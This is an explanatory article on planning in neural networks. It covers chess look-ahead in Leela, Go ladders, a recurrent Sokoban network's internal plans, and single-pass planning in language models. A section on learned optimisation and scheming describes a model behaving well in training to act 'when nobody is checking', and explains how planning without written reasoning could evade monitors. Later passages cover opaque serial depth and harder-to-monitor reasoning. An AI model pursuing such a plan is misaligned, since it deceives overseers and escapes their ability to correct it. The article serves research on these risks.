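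The results for the attention heads are harder to explain with many separate patterns. L12H12 connects the first and third plies across puzzles with different pieces on different squares. In the example from the experiment with piece movement heads, the rook is on d4, but the intervention blocks the attention for a rook's moves from h4. The intervention has a large effect in the heads for that type of piece and little effect in the others. A pattern matcher could use attention along a rook's lines of movement to check whether a file is open, but it would need to do this for many kinds of follow-up, so its patterns would have to share a general mechanism for moves that haven't been played yet.

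The reuse of L12H12 at different distances is probably the result that would be hardest for a pure pattern matcher to produce. If the network had learned separate patterns for three-ply and five-ply combinations, there would be no particular reason for both to send their information through the same head or to follow the same ranking of capture sequences. Such reuse would be expected if the network had learned a general relation between a move and its follow-up, and could apply it again further along the line. The exceptions Cruz found weaken this argument, and the evidence for the seventh ply adds little to it.

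Cruz calls the shared machinery "general pattern-matching mechanisms" and says the experiments cannot settle whether the network truly plans or matches sophisticated patterns. This fits Erik Jenner's view that planning and pattern matching are ends of a spectrum. By the definition of look-ahead used here, the experiments are evidence that T82 looks ahead three plies, and weaker evidence that it looks ahead five.

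That conclusion applies only to some positions. The puzzles were hard for a small network and T82 had solved them all, so the results don't show how often T82 looks ahead in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues say they do not claim it does so in every position. They left out puzzles that T82 failed because it may have been following a different line, and they couldn't test for a line they didn't know.

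Jenner and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not identify the algorithm. They found where the network holds some of the information and some of the routes that information takes, but not how the network decides that the rook belongs on h4. They contrast this with the work of other researchers, who trained a small transformer to find paths through trees and could work out its algorithm because the task was simple. Chess networks are much more complicated. Lin and colleagues' pathways show some of the steps for single positions, but not a general procedure either.

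Unfamiliar positions would test look-ahead better than more puzzles of the same kind. Cruz came close to such a test by constructing positions in which two different first moves each force mate in two after an immediate capture. None of the 4 million Lichess puzzles seemed to match, so T82's training may not have included such positions. Even in fairly simple examples, the network did not always choose a move that forced mate.

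A pattern matcher would fail in this way, but the details are less clear-cut. In one failed example, L12H12 still attended mainly, though weakly, to the squares of the two mating lines. When Cruz changed the position to make the competing rook moves less attractive, the network preferred the mates and the head attended to those squares much more strongly. There were only a few such positions, and Cruz gives no success rate. A larger set, or the version of chess with slightly different rules that Cruz proposes, would show whether the same mechanism finds the right move when the familiar patterns no longer apply.

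## Planning without search in Go and Sokoban

The evidence of look-ahead inside Leela's chess network weakens at about seven plies, but Go and Sokoban allow tests over much longer sequences of moves. In Go, a forced chase can last about 60 plies, and a network without search has to evaluate in one pass whether the chase will work. In Sokoban, a single-player puzzle, researchers trained a network without search and could still decode many of its moves 50 steps in advance.

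### Ladders in Go

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A ladder is a chase in which the attacker leaves a group with only one empty neighbouring point, and the defender extends the group by playing there. The group now has two empty neighbouring points, and the attacker takes one of them. As both sides repeat this, their stones form a diagonal staircase across the board. At the edge the group has no room left, and the attacker captures it.

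The chase fails if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies in its path, because the fleeing group can connect to that stone and escape. A single stone on the far side of the board can therefore decide whether the attacker's first move is good or bad.

Reading out a ladder can take about 60 moves, according to *How LZ reads out ladders*, a forum thread by the amateur player xela. Human beginners learn ladders quickly, but Go programs have long struggled with them. Many, including the original AlphaGo and KataGo, use a separate routine written to read ladders. Leela Zero (a different program from Leela Chess Zero) is an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero and has no such routine. Its network receives only the recent positions of the stones and whose turn it is.

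### How Leela Zero judges a ladder

Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) tested this network with its search switched off. Du generated 50 pairs of boards, each with one board that contained a ladder breaker and one that did not. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

Du then used activation patching to find where the network stores the difference. Leela Zero's network has 40 layers, each with 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. Du patched values from the board with a breaker into the run without one and measured how much of the drop in log probability this reproduced. Patching channel 118 in the first five layers changed only 1,805 numbers but reproduced 79.9% of the drop, enough to lower the probability of the ladder move from 39.7%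 to about 6%. The next most important channel reproduced 15.7%.

The speed of this judgement is evidence that the network does not simulate the chase internally. Information in Leela Zero can move at most two points in any direction per layer. In Du's example, the breaker is too far away to affect the ladder move until at least the fourth layer, and by the fifth, channel 118 already differs sharply between the two boards. A ladder needs four plies to advance one point diagonally, so the chase would take roughly 30 plies to cover the same distance, and five layers are probably too few to work through them in order.

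Du also found channels that, when plotted, seemed to play the ladder out, but they did not affect the network's choice. Du concludes that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics rather than an internal search.

In the simplest ladders, the only possible obstacle is a single stone, so a player needs only a heuristic that checks the diagonal path for one. These ladders therefore test how far a network can carry information across the board, and a network can pass without representing the moves in between. It can get a 60-ply sequence right by checking one strip of the board, whereas a three-ply chess combination may depend on the exact squares of six pieces.

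Du's results cover a narrow set of positions:

- The detailed analysis is of ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. The network has no built-in knowledge that a rotated board is equivalent, and it learned separate mechanisms for the four directions. Two of Du's collaborators found similar early channels for the other three.
- The ladders had one of only two starting lengths, because the network judged shorter and longer ones much worse. Du's explanation is that players almost never play a ladder out, so long ones are rare in the training games. The endgame tests in chess pointed the same way, with more mistakes at distances that few positions have.
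- Channel 118 does not detect ladders. When Du moved a black stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder, the channel hardly changed, although the network's move probabilities changed completely. Other parts of the network must recognise that a ladder exists.

How the network computes the values in channel 118 is also only partly clear. Du identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that contribute to it, but together they reproduced only 31.5% of the drop, about two fifths of what patching the channel itself achieves.

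Heuristics of this kind can support very strong play. Du cites an estimate that KataGo's 2022 network, using only its policy, played at the level of a top-100 European player. But such heuristics can also fail in unusual positions. A commenter on Du's study, who describes himself as an expert Go player, points to positions where Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is one move from capture. He thinks the network has learned "heuristics on top of heuristics" instead of a general method for counting a group's empty points, and that training has never corrected the errors in rare cases.

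### A puzzle that one push can ruin

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid of walls and floor squares and has to push every box onto a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and a box against a wall can move only along that wall. One careless push at the start can make a level unsolvable, even if the player doesn't run into the problem until dozens of steps later.

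Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, generated about 900,000 Sokoban training levels, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid. They trained networks on these levels with model-free reinforcement learning, in which the network tries moves in the actual game and training makes moves that led to higher rewards more likely. The network never gets the rules, a simulator in which to try out moves, or the results of a search to imitate.

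Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, later trained the same kind of network with these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step | −0.1 |
| Pushing a box onto a target | +1 |
| Pushing a box off a target | −1 |
| Completing the level | +10 |

A level requires a small sacrifice if the player can solve it only by pushing a box off a target. Training also favours early rewards, because it discounts each reward by 3% for every step of delay. The median training level takes 30 steps to solve, so at the start the completion bonus of 10 counts for only about 4.

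### Why waiting is a test of planning

The best network of Guez and colleagues is recurrent, meaning it keeps an internal state and updates it at every step. The state has a list of numbers for each square of the grid. Three layers update it in turn, and the network runs all three layers three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each round is called a tick. The state carries over between moves, so the network can use its earlier computation when it chooses the next move.

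After a billion steps of training, the recurrent network solved 99% of ordinary test levels. A large ResNet, which has no recurrence, solved 96%. A program that learned a model of the game and used it to simulate future moves solved 84%.

High scores alone don't show that the network plans, so Guez and colleagues also tested whether extra time would help it. They made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. The board didn't change, so any improvement had to come from the additional computation. On a harder set of levels, called medium, the success rate rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network showed no such gain.

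A network that improves a plan over time should do better after a pause, but so might one that only needs a few ticks to fill its internal state with useful information about the board. To distinguish the two, researchers had to find the plan inside the network.

The network's advantage over programs with explicit planning also has limits. A larger version of the network solved 80% of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes of testing, while a tree search guided by a smaller version solved 94% in ten hours.

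### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on a network of this type. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would step onto it later in the level and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe received only the network's 32 numbers for that square in one layer. Both did far better than probes given the board itself, so their predictions used something the network had computed.

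Together, the predictions for all squares form a map of routes, most of which connect boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, or 15 ticks, the map gradually matched the player's later moves more closely. This supports the idea that the network uses a pause to improve its plan. In some levels, the map first showed an obvious route that would not work, then changed to a longer one that did.

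They edited the map to test whether it controls the network's behaviour. They built levels with a short route, which the network would normally take, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success if the player took the long route and still solved the level.

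| What the edit changed | Levels | Success, best layer | Success with random patterns, same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's route | 200 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | 200 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 200 levels of each kind are simple and come from only 25 handmade levels, each used in eight orientations. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test on difficult levels by trying to change single moves. Edits to the planned box moves worked 49.3% of the time on average, while edits to the player's own route worked only 7.1% of the time. Some edits failed because the new move would have got a box stuck, and the network did not follow it. When they counted an edit as successful if it worked for any of the three other directions, the figures rose to 82.5% for box moves and 20.7% for the player's route. In hard levels, the plan for the boxes therefore seems to matter most.

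The network's plan extends far ahead. In the hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. They excluded the first five steps of each level, when the network is still forming its plan.

Bush and colleagues also followed the network through its first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately they could read a plan from a version of the network, the more additional levels that version solved after a five-step pause. The correlation was strong, and pausing began to help reliably only once the plan was well formed. Many abilities improve together during training, so this doesn't prove that one caused the other, but it fits the results of the edits.

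### Pacing before the first push

The network also gains time to plan when it isn't forced to wait, by walking in circles. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes returns to the same square without touching a box, even though each step reduces the reward by 0.1. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on the medium levels, and most started within the first five steps.

Several results suggest that most of these cycles serve to give the network more time to plan. When a cycle begins, the network's plan has an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 51%, compared with 68% at similar moments outside cycles. During a cycle, the score rises by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 otherwise. When the researchers made the player stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. When they replaced a cycle with a pause of the same length, the player followed the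 same path for at least the next 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels.

They also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than walking. These networks stood still more often as that penalty shrank, but the total number of steps they spent waiting or circling stayed about the same.

The network solved some Sokoban levels only when given six extra steps of computation. Without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. That push earns an immediate reward of 1 but can block the way for the other boxes. With the extra computation, the network delayed the reward and completed the level. This is one of the clearest cases in which longer computation inside a network, with no search outside it, leads the network to delay a reward in order to solve the whole problem.

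The cycles also mean that training taught the network to accept a small, certain loss for a better result later. The network got no reward for waiting itself, but circling before difficult pushes led to higher rewards on average, so training made it more common.

### How the network extends a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds its plan. They didn't need probes, because 59 of the network's 96 channels represent paths directly. For example, a high value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box on that square will move right. When they erased what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%.

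The network builds a path in four stages, which overlap in time.

1. The first layers mark squares next to boxes and targets as possible beginnings and ends of a path.
2. At each tick, the connections between neighbouring squares extend these pieces, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend a path more strongly in a straight line than around a corner, so the path turns mainly where it cannot continue straight.
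3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same connections carry these values back along a path that leads nowhere and erase its last few squares, which leaves room for another route.
4. If two routes start from the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

Separate long-term channels handle overlapping plans. If two boxes must cross the same square at different times and in different directions, these channels store the later move until the earlier one is finished.

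The fourth stage comes closer to search than anything researchers have found in Leela's chess networks, where the computations behind two candidate moves ran mostly separately. In the Sokoban network, two routes can be present at once and compete directly. In a level with two equally good routes, one suppressed the other within about two steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

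Whether this counts as search depends on how the plans must be compared. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They reported, with low confidence, that the network did not do this, because they could find no value attached to each plan. The 2025 study found that routes compete, but it found no ordinary estimate of each route's reward. The path channels do not represent a path's length. Shorter routes usually win because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers could make the network choose the longer of two routes by interfering with this process.

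So a network can behave as if it valued speed without storing a preference for speed anywhere that resembles the training reward. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. The network fits their definition, but its goal is the narrow one of connecting boxes to targets on a grid.

The main analysis covers one network, but the researchers found the same kinds of path channels, extension and competition in four others they trained from different random starting points.

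### Recurrent networks and networks of fixed depth

Leela's chess network processes every position with the same 15 layers, regardless of difficulty, and carries nothing over to the next move. The Sokoban network can continue an unfinished plan at the next step. Each step adds nine layers of computation, so a five-step pause adds 45.

| Network | Layers per move | State kept between moves | Source of the training signal | Longest range found inside |
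|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela (T82), chess | 15 | No | Search and game results | Weak evidence at 7 plies |
| Leela Zero, Go | 40 | No | Search and game results | A ladder's outcome, by a shortcut |
| Recurrent network, Sokoban | 9, plus 9 for each step of waiting | Yes | Rewards only | Box moves 50 steps ahead |

The distances can't be compared directly. A step in Sokoban moves the player one square, and many consecutive steps may carry out a single decision to push a box along a corridor. Sokoban also has no opponent whose replies the network has to predict.

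A fairer comparison is between two networks that play the same game. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet with 3.07 million parameters and a recurrent network with 1.29 million. They performed almost equally on ordinary levels, where the ResNet solved 97.9% and the recurrent network 99.3%. On medium levels, the ResNet solved 59.4% and the recurrent network 76.6%. The gap is wider on the harder levels, as one would expect if time to plan matters more there, but recurrence isn't the only difference between the two designs.

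The network did not need to repeat layers within a move either. Guez and colleagues trained a version with nine different layers that each ran once per move. It learned more slowly at first but ended up solving 94% of medium levels, compared with 91.5% for the version with three layers run three times. Both versions kept their state between moves, which a ResNet cannot do. Bush and colleagues report evidence that a ResNet also forms plans in Sokoban, so a network with a fixed number of layers can still represent a plan, but the fixed number limits how much it can improve the plan before acting.

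The Sokoban network soon stops benefiting from extra steps, even though a recurrent network with no limit on its running time in principle escapes the limit that complexity theory places on a single pass. Its success rate drops slightly when the initial pause is longer than 16 steps. Taufeeque and colleagues also adapted it to larger grids and tested it on simple zigzag corridors, where the only difficulty is the length of the path. It solved all of them up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, no matter how long it waited.

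The cause seems to be that the network cannot keep a very long path stable, which limits how much extra time helps. In the 2025 study, multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 ones.

The Sokoban player can gain time to plan by walking in a circle, because the boxes stay where they are. A chess program could not do this, since an idle move would give the opponent a turn. A recurrent chess network would need to run for longer before it moved, and someone would have to build or train it to decide when to stop.

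### What small worlds leave open

Any foresight in the weights of AlphaZero and Leela could be a compressed copy of what their searches found. The Sokoban network was trained without search results, but it learned by trial and error, over a billion steps or more, to extend paths, abandon dead ends and wait before an irreversible push. Search is therefore not the only source of foresight in a network's weights.

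Sokoban suits this kind of learning unusually well. Every push affects only neighbouring squares, and the network has a matching set of numbers for each square, connected to those of its neighbours. This lets a path across the board be represented as a path through the network's internal state. Guez and colleagues found that an ordinary recurrent network without this spatial structure solved only 74% of levels, compared with 99% for the network that had it. Company and government plans have no such layout, and neither do most plans in chess, where a bishop can affect a square across the board in one move.

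The levels are also small, the player sees the whole board, and each move always has the same effect, so a fixed sequence of moves can solve a level. Against an opponent, a plan needs an answer to every reply that matters. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they call it an open question whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in a general environment.

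Sokoban also provides little evidence about large sacrifices. Its long-range difficulty is mostly in avoiding pushes that can't be undone. The player loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target, a tenth of the bonus for completing the level. None of these studies measures how often the network does this or whether it does so only when necessary. A direct test would use levels that the player can solve only by pushing several boxes off their targets, and would raise the penalty until the network stopped doing so.

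## What the game results imply for patience in models without a planner

When a chess network gives up a knight to reach mate, or a Sokoban network walks in circles before a difficult push, it takes a loss now for a larger gain later. Most people would call this patience in a person. In a neural network, "patience" can mean any of three abilities, and a network may have one without the others.

### Three meanings of patience

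Look-ahead means representing later steps and using them to choose the current one. Leela's policy network does this over about three plies in forcing lines.

A learned preference is a tendency to choose moves that succeeded in training, without representing how they lead to success. One example is a preference for a positional sacrifice that shuts in the enemy king. The preference is only as reliable as its training examples, so the network may make the same sacrifice in an unusual position where the king can escape.

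Persistence is the ability to keep to one plan over many decisions. The Sokoban network has this ability because its internal state carries planned routes from one step to the next.

An AI model that does a company's purchasing might turn down a cheap offer for several reasons. It may have worked out that accepting would cost the company a reliable supplier next year. It may have learned from many examples that careful buyers refuse such offers. Or it may be following a plan it settled on last month. The refusal looks the same in each case, but the reason would affect how the model behaves if it received an unfamiliar kind of offer or if someone deleted its notes.

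### A plan worked out again at every move

Leela's chess policy carries none of its computation from one move to the next. The original T82 network receives the last eight positions, which record only what happened on the board. Jenner and colleagues tried replacing this history with zeros, copies of the current position, and an invented sequence. The network's output usually changed little, but in some positions it changed a lot for reasons they could not explain. The version they fine-tuned to ignore the history plays as well as the original.

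In the g6 puzzle, that version finds the rook move just as it would if someone else had made the sacrifice. It completes the plan because the plan's next move is also the best move in the new position.

Steady play of this kind depends on each new computation agreeing with the one before. If a plan takes ten moves and the network's top choice continues it 95% of the time, the network completes it without a break only about 60% of the time. A break does no harm if the new plan is as good, but a network that keeps switching between good plans may finish none of them, as happened with the transformers trained on Stockfish's evaluations. Recomputing is useful when the opponent makes a mistake, because the network can switch to a better plan without being committed to an earlier one.

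A language model is in a slightly different position because it produces text one token at a time and reads everything before each token, including its own earlier output. It can also reuse internal values it computed for that text, so something it worked out at the end of one line can affect the next. In a standard transformer, however, those values depend only on the text and the weights, so running the same model on the same text would recreate them. A plan that lasts through a long task must therefore be written in the text or be something the model can work out from it again.

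### Learned optimisation and scheming

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues describe a trained network that runs its own optimisation, searching through possible actions or plans for one that scores well on an objective represented inside the network. Training shapes that objective only indirectly, so it may differ from the one the designers intended, and the difference may show only in new situations.

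Jenner and colleagues suggest Leela as a toy setting for studying this risk, but T82 meets only part of the definition. It represents later moves, yet nobody has shown that it compares lines of play as a search does, or found an internal objective that a researcher could change to make it pursue something other than winning. The Sokoban network comes closer to meeting it, with the narrow goal of connecting boxes to targets.

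Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* concerns a model that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Such a model has to connect its present behaviour with a distant benefit, which requires some long-range planning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls opaque reasoning ability a key risk factor for scheming. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) explains that researchers in earlier experiments induced models to scheme and caught them by reading their written reasoning, so a model that could plan without writing anything down might avoid detection.

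A learned preference like those found in chess is unlikely to produce scheming by itself. AlphaZero's training rewards a sacrifice because the resulting win comes within the same game and the training program records it. In Carlsmith's scenario, the benefit comes after training, so no training example contains it. The model would have to work out the benefit for itself or learn the idea from the many texts about people who wait for the right moment to act.

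Patience may not require many steps of reasoning, though. "Behave well now, and act when nobody is checking" is a short plan even if years pass between its two parts. Carrying it out against attentive overseers would take much more planning, but a model that can plan only a few steps in one pass could still aim for a payoff far in the future.

Scheming also requires an aim that extends beyond the current task, and the game results provide no evidence of one. AlphaZero's training labels cover only the current game, so training does not reward the network for losing one game to gain in the next. A policy could play every correct sacrifice in chess without any preference about what happens after the game.

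### Whether the chess results carry over

The best reason to expect something similar in language models is that training can put the results of a search into a network's weights. T82 is a clear case because it never trained alongside its own search and instead, according to Jenner and colleagues, learned by imitating an earlier model's search results. Language models may absorb some results of deliberation in the same way, since they learn from text that people, and increasingly other models, often produced after long thought.

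A model can have an ability that doesn't show in its answers. For example, BT4 held much of the information about a winning attack in one position, but an irrelevant pawn led it to miss a mate in one. A test that looks only at a language model's answers could miss planning ability in a similar way.

The reasons for caution are at least as strong. In chess, the whole situation is visible and the rules never change. A search program can also label millions of positions by playing out the moves that follow. No program can do that for a hiring decision or a negotiation. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly, and they say that their results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models.

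Most language-model training also puts less pressure on a network to plan. In pre-training, a model predicts the next word of an existing text. If it fails to plan for the word "accountant" and predicts "a" instead of "an", it still continues from the correct "an" in the text. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning, which have to continue from their own mistakes, may face more pressure to plan.

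The chess results show that a network can learn to look ahead in a single pass. Separate measurements are needed to determine how far language models do this.

### What language models solve without written reasoning

Many current language models work through a problem in writing, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) let open models write this chain, then erased it before they answered. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did.

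The models had learned to rely on their written reasoning, so those losses don't measure the best that a single pass could achieve. He and colleagues therefore also prove limits that hold however a model is trained. A fixed number of layers can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps, which puts a ceiling on the accuracy that any such computation can reach on each task.

In one of the researchers' tasks, the model receives a long list of rearrangements of five objects and must work out their combined effect. If a widely held conjecture about circuits is correct, a transformer that doesn't write down intermediate results can do no better than guess. Small transformers that wrote down the running result solved lists of every length tested, up to 128, but dropped to chance when the researchers erased what the models had written. Like the theorem about chess on ever larger boards, this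 limit doesn't establish how well a particular model can do on a short problem.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured planning directly on short problems. Each problem is a star-shaped graph with several equally long branches leading out from a centre. The model receives a list of the graph's connections and the node at the end of one branch, and has to name the first node on that branch. All the branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the right one from end to end. The number of nodes in a branch sets the planning depth.

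| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth with above-chance results |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Training from scratch at one depth | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuning at one depth | 5 |
| Best fine-tuned models | Tested beyond their training depth | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | A few worked examples in the prompt | 7 |

These figures are generous because a model gets credit for a depth if it does detectably better than chance with at least one number of branches, even if it usually fails. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, ran with its hidden reasoning switched off. Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune it, so training might achieve a depth greater than seven.

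The limit seems to come largely from training rather than from the architecture. Models trained directly on problems of depth six, seven or eight never did better than chance, yet models trained on shallower problems could solve some at those depths. Xu and colleagues also cite work in which small transformers planned at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly after training on a mixture of shallow and deep problems. When a model is rewarded only for a complete solution, it is unlikely to find a deep strategy by accident, but it can extend a shallow one.

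AlphaZero's training loop also builds longer plans from shorter ones, which may be one reason chess networks find moves whose benefit comes nine plies later. A different training schedule might likewise raise a language model's score on these graphs.

Xu and colleagues also tried distillation, teaching the small transformer to solve the graphs with written steps and then gradually removing those steps. On graphs with two branches, the model then planned perfectly at depth six in a single pass, twice the depth it had reached without distillation. The method did not fully extend to more complicated graphs.

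A model can do a fair amount of mathematics in one pass. When Redwood Research had Anthropic's Opus 4.5 answer relatively easy competition problems immediately, it solved 45%. Adding meaningless filler before the answer, such as a row of numbers, raised this to 51%, and repeating the problem many times had a similar effect.

This resembles the Sokoban network's improvement after a pause, but the cause is different. The Sokoban network runs more layers in sequence during the pause. Filler tokens let a transformer do more computation in parallel without adding layers between the question and the answer. The argument of He and colleagues therefore implies that filler can help a model approach a task's ceiling but not exceed it.

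### Words chosen in advance

A language model's answers alone can't show whether it represents a later step. Like the Leela experiments, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information a probe can read from information that affects the output.

Hanna and Ameisen also require the future word to influence the words before it. This backward planning, as they call it, is the closest equivalent in language to look-ahead in chess. They tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", a model must already represent "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably predicted "an", and the two smallest always predicted "a".

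The researchers found features inside the models that represent the coming noun. Removing these features made "an" less likely. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed the task but did much better when the researchers multiplied the strength of the same features by five. These models had part of the mechanism but did not use it effectively, so a low score on a planning test does not necessarily mean the ability is entirely missing.

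The plan in this task reaches only one word ahead. In a 2025 Anthropic study, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned further ahead when writing rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen report that a feature for "rabbit" controlled both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the Anthropic researchers changed the planned word, the rest of the line changed to fit the new one.

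The Qwen-3 models showed much less planning. The largest rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, and steering it towards a different rhyme worked in about 40% of cases. But the words it wrote under steering did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original words did. It seems to keep track of the required sound and choose a fitting word near the end of the line. Planning improved with size in these experiments, though even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely planned several words ahead. Larger models may plan more, and the couplet result for Claude suggests that some do.

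### Written reasoning as a search outside the network

A tree search improves a chess network's play by calling the network repeatedly and storing the results outside it. Written reasoning helps a language model in much the same way. Each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out a computation of any length. With written steps, the models of Xu and colleagues solved graphs of depth 20, the deepest tested, after only 20 training updates. That result is comparable to Leela playing with search, while GPT-5.4's depth of seven is comparable to Leela's policy head playing alone.

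Written reasoning is less dependable than a chess tree search in that the language model must both produce each step and judge whether it is sound, so a mistake can persist to the end. In the search, the rules of chess guarantee that every position is legal and that any checkmate found is real. However, people can read written reasoning, which is an advantage for overseers.

A model's design partly determines how much it can work out between the points where people can read its reasoning. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this as the longest sequence of elementary operations between two readable points. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper limits between 4,490 and 11,662. They add that, under standard conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve a general form of planning in which actions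 have uncertain results. They take this as a sign that a network would struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, d numbers per token and S tokens of text:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the numbers per token raises this by about 5%, whereas doubling the layers doubles it. Depth has grown slowly in open models, and none that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000. The units are single arithmetic operations, so thousands of them may add up to only a few steps of a plan.

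The same limit applies to an agent that works for days if it stores its notes and summaries as text, because each pass is still short and the notes have to carry the plan from one pass to the next. The limit would not apply to a model that passed its internal values directly to its next step instead of writing words. A thousand such steps by the 60-layer model would have a depth of more than five million. Such a model might refine a plan privately before acting, as the Sokoban network does.

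Sheffield and colleagues note that the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessors. They say the cause is unclear but think a deeper design may have contributed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it.
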